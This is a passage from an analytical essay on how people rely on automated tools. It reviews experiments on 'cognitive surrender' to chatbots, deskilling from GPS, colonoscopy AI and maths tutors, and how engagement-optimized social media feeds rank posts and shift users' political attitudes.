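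Some clerks also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. If a clerk steers the interview toward the profile she thinks a client needs and then accepts the result, the statistics count her as deferring to the computer. The 99.4% figure therefore overstates how often the software decided, by an unknown amount.

The clerk has little incentive to check the profile, because she has to do the checking and defend any change, while the unemployed person bears the loss if the profile is wrong. Careful clerks might still have made more corrections under different rules. Poland eventually scrapped the system after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on data protection grounds.

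### Cognitive surrender

Chatbot users usually aren't supervised or flying a plane, so experiments with them give a better idea of how people rely on AI when they are free to ignore it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 people. It defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that the answer replaces the person's own reasoning. It distinguishes this from offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the result, as when they use a calculator.

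Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the solver must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, but many people think of 100. Participants could consult ChatGPT beside each question as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one the rest of the time, with a short, confident explanation in both cases.

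In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Without AI, people got 46% of the questions right. With it, they got 71% right when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong. Access to AI also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

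Constantin (2026), in the news report *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, wrote that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but that figure covers only the questions on which people chose to ask the AI. Across all the questions where the AI was set to be wrong, people asked it and then followed its answer about 42% of the time. Even that overstates its influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided. Someone who had already settled on 100 minutes and then saw the AI give the same answer counts as following it. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the damage, and it is still considerable.

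The experiment also can't show what participants were thinking. Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that participants took from the AI as surrender, but some may have checked the AI's explanation and been fooled by it.

In a second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each question. They did worse overall but followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time. In the third, 450 people took part online. Half received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they were right.

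| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice, having asked | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice, having asked | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People who received both payment and feedback rejected wrong advice more than twice as often, and accepted right advice slightly more often. Most still followed wrong advice when they had asked for it. They also got much better at answering without AI, so much of the improvement may have come from trying harder. Having a faulty AI available lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with working alone, against about 12 for the others. This comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without AI, but it doesn't suggest that bad advice did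 less harm.

Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Marcoccia and colleagues found that payment helped only a little with their questions about films, so feedback may account for much of the effect in this experiment. Outside the laboratory, few people learn within seconds whether a chatbot was right.

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was not usually right. Participants may have trusted it because of their experience with more accurate chatbots, and those who reported more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers. But a single session can't show how trust develops over months of use.

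### Algorithm aversion

Other experiments have found people trusting algorithms too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five studies in which people could stake their pay on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human. People who had first watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion and found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

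Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made estimates and forecasts, such as how popular a song would become, and gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise.

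These findings can be reconciled, because Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after watching it fail, whereas Logg's received advice without seeing how it had turned out. Most chatbot advice is like the advice in Logg's study, because its mistakes are seldom discovered. Even seeing mistakes doesn't always put people off. When feedback showed Shaw and Nave's participants that the chatbot was often wrong, they accepted more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones on the questions where they still consulted it.

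Relying too little on a tool also leads to mistakes. The professional forecasters in Logg's research gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Teaching them to distrust algorithms would have made their forecasts worse.

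## Skill loss: what navigation aids, diagnostic AI and tutoring tools show

People who leave a task to a tool may lose the skill to do it themselves, which is called deskilling. An example is an accountant who could do long division at school but can't after twenty years of using spreadsheets. Deskilling can also make it harder to spot the tool's mistakes, because that takes some of the same skill.

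People also use the word loosely for two other problems. A child who has always had a calculator may never learn long division, so she has missed a skill rather than lost one. A shopkeeper who multiplies well may miss an absurd total because he has stopped checking the till. He does worse only while using the till, and would still get the sum right if it broke.

Each problem needs its own test. A researcher can find out whether a tool stops people learning by giving it to some beginners and not to others, then testing everyone without it. To find out whether it weakens an existing skill, she has to test experienced people before and after a period of use, and compare them with similar people who didn't use it. If people only pay less attention when they have the tool, their performance should recover some time after they stop using it.

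Ordinary school or work records rarely allow such comparisons. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

### Satellite navigation

People find their way mainly by following a route, learned as actions tied to places (such as turning left at the church), or by building a mental map of where landmarks lie in relation to each other. A mental map takes more attention, but it lets a driver work out another way when a bridge is closed. It depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, while route-following depends on a region involved in habits. Turn-by-turn directions resemble route-following, except that the driver doesn't need to remember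 the turns.

In 2008 Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes with a GPS device, with a paper map, or from memory after a guide had shown them the way once. The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than the other two groups. They were also worse than the guided group at pointing back to the start and sketching the route. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers blamed unfamiliarity with the technology, a screen too small to show the walker and the destination together, and constant updates that kept people looking down.

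People have since become familiar with navigating by phone, but they probably still stare at the screen. A later experiment, *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, found that people whose device showed them a route simply followed it. They recognized fewer scenes afterwards than people with a paper map that had no route on it. In both experiments, people learned less about a place when a device guided them through it, as a taxi passenger probably would too. Neither experiment tested whether people become worse at learning places in general.

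Brain imaging has the same limit. Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, scanned people while they navigated a film simulation of London's Soho. When people chose their own way, activity in the hippocampus rose and fell with the demands of the streets ahead. When they followed instructions, activity was lower and no longer tracked those demands. Lower activity during one journey doesn't necessarily mean that the region has been harmed, although headlines announced that satnavs "switch off" parts of the brain.

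Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested whether using GPS has a lasting effect on spatial memory. They asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, for their lifetime hours of GPS use, then had them navigate virtual mazes without any aid. In one maze, 12 paths led out from the centre of a landscape with mountains, trees and pyramids, and some had an object at the end. Participants saw the paths two at a time and had to learn which of each pair to take. They could memorize a rule, such as "go left when I see the pyramids", or build a mental map of where the right paths lay among the landmarks. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that the rules gave wrong answers and only a mental map still worked.

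Drivers with more GPS experience relied less on mental maps, noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps of a second maze. The links were weak. Lifetime GPS use was clearly related to five of the 11 measures, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.26, so it accounted for about 4 to 7% of the differences between people in those scores.

Thirteen of the drivers came back three years later. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most on some of the measures. The strongest correlation was −0.68, but with so few people the plausible range ran from −0.91 (very strong) to −0.10 (very weak).

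Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS use probably causes the decline, but warn that some of their correlations could be spurious. Their main argument is that heavy users didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower, so they weren't using GPS to make up for a weakness. This isn't very convincing, because the ratings were a poor guide to navigation ability. In one maze, the ratings were unrelated to performance. In the other, people who rated their sense of direction highly learned the paths faster but made more mistakes once the pairs of paths changed.

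Other researchers have found the link that was missing in Montreal. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) found in two studies with 249 people that those who used turn-by-turn directions more reported a poorer sense of direction. A meta-analysis by Laura Miola and colleagues, published the same year, also found weak links between heavier GPS use and poorer navigation on some measures. Pooling correlations makes them more precise but can't show what causes what. People who get lost easily have good reason to use GPS, and GPS may also make them get lost more easily. Randomly assigning some drivers to go without GPS for a year would provide better evidence of cause than another survey.

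### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

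The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI software arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The study covered 1,443 unaided examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. It would be surprising if the doctors in their own study, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, had forgotten how to recognize an adenoma in three months. If Budzyń and colleagues are right, these doctors would need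 to pay closer attention more than they would need retraining.

Other things may have changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the period before AI was introduced and 1,382 in the period after, so the doctors were busier and were probably seeing different patients. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those rates had been partly luck. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI. The number found per examination stayed the same for advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer.

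A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 followed doctors for longer and found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's registry uses this figure because it doesn't require a laboratory test.

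| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 past colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did clearly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and seem to have kept some of that gain afterwards. But some of them did only a few examinations in the last phase, and the retained gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The tool therefore helped these doctors while they had it, but they learned little or nothing from using it.

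The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the software had been permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland could fade once the tool is gone. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and doctors who never came to rely on it would have lost little skill by using it.

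However, the Norwegian result isn't precise enough to rule out a modest loss. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding Polish figure, for adenomas, was 0.69. A decline as steep as the Polish one looks unlikely in Norway, but a decline half that size is plausible.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

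### Mathematics with a chatbot

Unlike experienced doctors, students and trainees are still acquiring their skills. Experiments on them are stronger because researchers can randomly assign who gets the tool.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of them, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without help. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks, some had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and some had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints and not answers. The table shows average scores, calculated from the textbook classes' averages and the estimated effect of each tool.

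| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with studying from a textbook, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. The hint-giving tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

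An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, looks into the cause and concludes that the students mainly used the plain chatbot as a crutch and skipped the thinking. The message they sent it most often was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent the same message, the chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time. But the students did not do much worse on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong, which suggests that its mistakes were not the main cause. Newer models seldom get school mathematics wrong, so they mislead students less but are more tempting to rely on.

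Teachers had also supplied the tutor, but not the chatbot, with correct solutions and common mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much of the tutor's advantage came from giving hints.

Students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. A student who sees her practice scores rise has no obvious reason to stop using the chatbot.

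AI help doesn't always hinder learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT showed learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. No help is a weaker comparison than the textbook and notes in the Turkish classrooms. The help was also fixed text attached to each problem, so people couldn't ask it to solve the next one.

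### Programming and essays

Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Most had been coding for seven years or more, but Trio was new to them. Half had a chatbot that could write the complete solution if they asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, was told to work as fast as possible, and then took a quiz without AI.

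According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, programmers with the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. The chatbot users finished only slightly sooner, and the difference could have been due to chance. Some of them spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without the chatbot learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

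How people used the chatbot seemed to matter a great deal. The researchers watched every screen recording and sorted the users into six patterns:

| Pattern | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Let the AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
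| Left all the coding to the AI | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix their errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

This doesn't show that copying a successful pattern would help someone learn, because people chose their own patterns. The curious ones may have asked more questions and also learned more whatever they did. The groups were tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Random assignment supports only the overall result that having the chatbot reduced what people learned in a single session. Participants were also under time pressure, and someone who sets out to learn a library might use the same chatbot differently.

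*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, released in 2025 by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known study of AI and writing, but its evidence is much weaker. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. One group used ChatGPT, one a search engine and one neither. Activity in different parts of the brain was least coordinated in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group couldn't correctly quote a line from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

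People remember little of a text they didn't write, so the quoting result is better evidence of who wrote the essays than of anyone's ability to write. The suggestion of lasting harm is based on a later session for which only 18 people returned. Nine of them had been using ChatGPT and now wrote without it, and their brain activity was less coordinated than that of people who had practised writing unaided. Critics objected that the sample was far too small for so many comparisons of brain activity. The comparison was also unequal, because the unaided writers had already done the task that way three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it unaided for the first time.

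### How skill loss can feed on itself

As someone's skill fades, the tool looks better by comparison, so she has less reason to do the task herself, though she could in principle start practising again.

A worked example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A courier who knows her city picks a good route for 85% of her deliveries, and her navigation app does so for 80%. Planning routes while driving is tiring, and she would give up 7 points of success to be spared it. Planning a route herself is therefore worth 85 − 7 = 78 to her, slightly less than the 80 she gets from the app, so she delegates. In general, she delegates when

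*s* − *e* < *t*

where *s* is her success rate, *e* is what the effort costs her and *t* is the tool's success rate. Suppose that without practice her own rate then falls by 5 points a year.

| Years with the app | Her success rate | Worth to her after effort | App's success rate | What giving up the app would cost her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 78 | 80 | 2 |
| 1 | 80 | 73 | 80 | 7 |
| 2 | 75 | 68 | 80 | 12 |

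At the start she is the better navigator and uses the app only to save effort. After two years the app navigates better than she does, so using it makes sense even if she doesn't mind the effort. Anyone who reviewed her choice then would say she was obviously right to use the app, although it hasn't improved. The last column roughly measures her dependence, which has grown from 2 points to 12.

Still, while the app works, the courier is 2 points better off every year than if she had never used it. If it is unavailable for a share *q* of her deliveries, then after two years, relying on it is worth 80 − 12*q* to her. That is more than the 78 she would have had without it, as long as *q* is below one in six. After four years, the limit is one in 11. Navigation apps fail much less often than that, so a courier can reasonably let the skill go. The calculation comes out differently when a single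 failure can be fatal, as it was for the pilots of Air France flight 447.

If planning one route in five herself were enough to stay at 85%, she could also keep her skill with an average loss of only 0.4 points. But on any particular morning the app is the better choice, so she will practise only if she makes it a rule.

The steady 5-point fall is the weakest assumption in the example. If skill doesn't fade, as in the Norwegian trial, the loop never starts. The courier might also not know her own success rate. The Turkish students misjudged how much they had learned in a single lesson, and a courier who hasn't planned a route for two years could easily believe she is still at 85% and wrongly count on her own skill as a backup.

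### Losing the stars

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power over one's life, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars. This seems right for a city driver, who can read a sign or ask a stranger if her phone dies. It is less true of a warship's crew, who may need the skill as a backup if an enemy jams their satellite navigation. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching celestial navigation in 2015, years after dropping it, for roughly this reason.

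Dahmani and Bohbot cite research by Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs on a different problem, faced by Inuit travellers in northern Canada. Inuit traditionally find their way by the wind, the shape of snowdrifts and the sky. A GPS device gives the most direct route, whether or not that route is safe. A traveller who has only the device can therefore be in danger even when it works perfectly, because the traditional skill included judging safety. Aporta and Higgs also describe the fulfilment people get from engaging fully with what they do and where they are. Someone who values that fulfilment loses it even if the device is reliable.

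Programmers are closer to the Inuit than to the city driver, at least for now, because they still need the skill they risk losing. The chatbot users fell furthest behind in debugging, which people need to notice when AI has written faulty code. If something more reliable than programmers can check the code, debugging may become as dispensable as navigating by the stars. Programmers would still need to understand enough to tell whether the program does what they wanted.

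The argument from celestial navigation also assumes that people with the tool do at least as well as they once did without it. That is true of satellite positioning. It's less certain in the Polish hospitals, where doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the hospitals introduced it. The difference could be due to chance or a change in patients, but nobody can call the loss of skill there harmless until a better study rules out a real decline.

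## Engagement optimization: from followed channels to algorithmic feeds

When a route planner or a diagnostic program makes a mistake, people can in principle find out, because the train doesn't run or the growth turns out to be harmless. A social media feed has no such right answer, so the company behind it needs another measure of success. Most use engagement, such as clicks and viewing time. Over about fifteen years, companies that tuned their feeds to raise engagement took over most of the choosing their users once did.

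### From followed accounts to strangers

Early social media users chose their sources and saw whatever those sources posted. Someone who joined Instagram in 2010 picked some accounts to follow and scrolled through their photos, newest first. Twitter (now X) worked the same way. A chronological feed can be dull, but a bored user knows to follow different people.

Companies then began to rank the posts. Facebook made a ranked version of its News Feed the default in 2009, and Twitter and Instagram introduced ranking in 2016. Users still picked the accounts they followed, but software now determined which posts came first, and so which ones users saw before they stopped reading.

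TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, made following accounts almost unnecessary. Its For You page shows videos from across the app, mostly by people the user has never heard of, and an algorithm picks each one by predicting what she will most want to see next. Meta responded with Reels, short recommended videos from strangers, which it added to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021.

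Video services went through a similar change. Viewers used to pick each programme, but in 2012 Netflix began starting the next episode automatically, and in 2015 YouTube began doing the same with a recommended video. Autoplay makes a recommendation the default, because the video plays unless the viewer stops it. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, two Netflix executives, wrote in 2015 that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's head of product, put the figure for YouTube at more than 70% in 2018.

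Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Over the previous two years, those shares had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. The opinion, issued that November, rejected a claim by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Meta, which owns both platforms, holds an illegal monopoly.

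The FTC appealed, and Meta filed its reply on 20 August 2026, according to MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes lower figures from that brief, less than 15% for Facebook and 5% for Instagram. These figures measure the share of posts in the main feed that come from friends, and the court had already reported them, so they don't show a further fall. The Facebook figure also depends on what counts as a friend's post. Another Meta document put it at 25%, possibly because it included posts that friends had reshared from elsewhere.

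Engagement optimization was one of several causes. The court also lists the spread of smartphones, faster mobile data, better AI, competition from TikTok and a growing reluctance to post in public. It adds that many people's lists of friends had gone stale, full of classmates and people they once met at a party. The shift is a fairly clear case of drift, because most of the changes made sense at the time and probably no one at Facebook in 2009 was planning for people to spend five-sixths of their time there on things their friends hadn't posted.

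### How a feed ranks posts

Companies differ in the details, but a typical ranking system works like this:

1. It gathers candidates, which are recent posts from accounts the user follows and, in most feeds today, posts from strangers.
2. For each candidate, it predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions. Twitter's system predicted ten of them in April 2023, including replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe.
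3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set for that action.
4. It adds up the results to get a score.
5. It sorts the candidates by score and shows the highest first.

In symbols, a post's score is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

where each *p* is the predicted chance of one action and each *w* is its weight. The probabilities are forecasts about the user, which can be right or wrong. The weights are decisions about what the company wants more of. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*.

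Suppose Joan opens an app that could put either her friend Ana's photo of her new baby or a stranger's clip of a passenger screaming at cabin crew at the top of her feed. If asked, Joan would give the photo nine out of ten and the clip three. The numbers in the table are invented, except that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like.

| Action | Weight | Chance for Ana's photo | Points | Chance for the clip | Points |
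|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 60% | 0.60 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Reply | 27 | 4% | 1.08 | 6% | 1.62 |
| Linger for two minutes | 10 | 2% | 0.20 | 15% | 1.50 |
| **Score** | | | **1.88** | | **3.17** |

The clip ranks first. Joan is twelve times as likely to like the photo, but a like earns few points, and she might well stop to watch the row and reply to the stranger with her opinion of such behaviour. The clip could rank first even if all six predictions were perfectly accurate. Her ratings of nine and three have no effect because the formula doesn't include them. If the company counted a like as 4 instead of 1, the photo would win by 3.68 to 3.32, with no change in Joan or the two posts.

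The number of clips a feed chooses from also matters. Suppose only one in 10,000 strangers' clips scores higher than the best post from Joan's friends. If the system considers ten million clips, 1,000 will rank above that post, and she will have to scroll past them all to reach it unless the company reserves room for friends. A feed that draws on the whole platform can therefore push friends almost out of sight even if the typical friend's post scores much higher than the typical stranger's.

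### When engagement misleads

A company could reply that people show what they want by what they do, so a clip that holds Joan's attention must be giving her something. Economists call this revealed preference, as opposed to the stated preferences people give when asked. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that revealed preference breaks down when people act on impulse. They describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking. A considerate host might refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes somebody will take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, but the host can't tell the two cases apart from how much the guest has eaten.

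Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item in the feed has a chance *p* of gripping the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It enjoys the feed until it has had enough, and after each item there is a chance *q* that it still wants more. It also decides whether to open the app. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

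Let *v* be the average value of an item she still wants, and *W* the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. If she stays until she has had enough, the average session then has

length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The terms with *q* cover the items she wanted, and those with *p* cover the ones she watched after she'd had enough, which give her nothing and still use up her time. The table shows the results for *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

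| Feed | *q* | *p* | Clips she wanted | Extra clips | Session length | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.900 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.923 | 0.5 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More gripping | 0.900 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Much more gripping | 0.900 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4.0 |

A company could lengthen a user's sessions from 11 clips to 14 by making the feed more interesting or more gripping. The data on session length would look the same either way, but the first change leaves her better off and the second removes most of the benefit she got from the app. If the feed becomes much more gripping, a session leaves her worse off than if she hadn't opened the app, and if she can see that coming, she will stop opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often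 among the heaviest users.

The company in this model has no advertisers and wants only to make its users happy, but it still fails because it can observe only their engagement. Changing how social media companies make money might therefore help less than people expect, unless the companies also change what they measure.

It's debatable whether people's considered plans should always take priority over their impulses. Someone who meant to read about pension reform but enjoyed half an hour of dog videos instead may decide that the plan was a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that appealing to impulse doesn't always make people worse off. Their model shows how a company could misjudge what users want by relying on engagement, but finding out how often this happens requires asking users.

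### What users say about their feeds

Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts the ranking system would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, about each post, whether the person wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

People slightly preferred the ranked posts overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). The ranked posts expressed more anger (by 0.47), and the political ones expressed more hostility toward the other side (by 0.24). After reading the ranked posts, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

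These results don't suggest that people dislike ranked feeds. But 0.06 is a very small improvement for a system meant to pick out the posts each person will care about, and Twitter's internal tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. By users' own account, the ranking did worse on political posts than showing the newest ones.

Epstein and colleagues measured how well posts matched users' values. They asked 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Users' values matched posts from the accounts they had chosen to follow fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts that the ranking promoted from those same accounts tended to go against their values, with a correlation of −0.15.

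The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies caused the mismatch. People's likes and reposts fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, but the ranking gives them a lot of weight, so someone who argues with posts she can't stand may get more of them. This is still a guess, because the study didn't test the cause and only 149 people supplied usable data on likes, reposts and replies.

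An obvious remedy is to add stated preferences to the formula. Suppose the company also predicts whether Joan would say she wants more posts like this. It estimates a 90% chance for Ana's photo and 30% for the clip, and gives this prediction a weight of 3. The photo then outscores the clip, 4.58 to 4.07. According to Milli and colleagues, many platforms already do something similar but still rely mainly on engagement. One reason is that people answer surveys far less often than they click on posts, so their answers are harder to predict.

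Stated preferences have problems too. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty posts for each person by what that person had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had dropped posts from the other political side. Hostility toward the other side was about as common as before. People may sincerely want a feed that confirms their views. But the researchers had few posts to choose from, and half of those came from the engagement ranking. A platform with millions of posts might find some from the other side that people would be glad to read.

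### Switching the algorithm on and off

A feed that picks different posts from the ones people would choose might also change what they think. Two large experiments tested this, and their results seem to conflict.

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

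*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching between X's chronological and algorithmic feeds in both directions. X lets users choose their feed, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without the company's help. They recruited active users in the United States in summer 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. At the start, 76% were on the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% were on the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had been using.

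The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets where the paper states them. For the three attitudes and the combined measure, a positive number means a conservative shift.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04, no clear effect |
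| Sees investigations of Donald Trump as unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, no clear effect |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01, no clear effect |
| All these attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02, no clear effect |
| Partisanship and polarization | 0.00, no clear effect | 0.00, no clear effect |

Switching to the algorithmic feed had small effects, and some of the intervals come close to zero. About 25% of the people who switched called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 5.5 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 10.2). Those who switched were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0).

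The algorithm did not change which party people identified with, or how much warmer they felt toward their own party than toward the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these loyalties are too settled to change in a few weeks, whereas opinions about current events are less fixed. The shift seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

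Switching the algorithm off did not move attitudes back, and this half of the experiment is consistent with the Meta study. The reported statistics for the combined measure imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so a reversal as large as the original shift (−0.12) is very unlikely.

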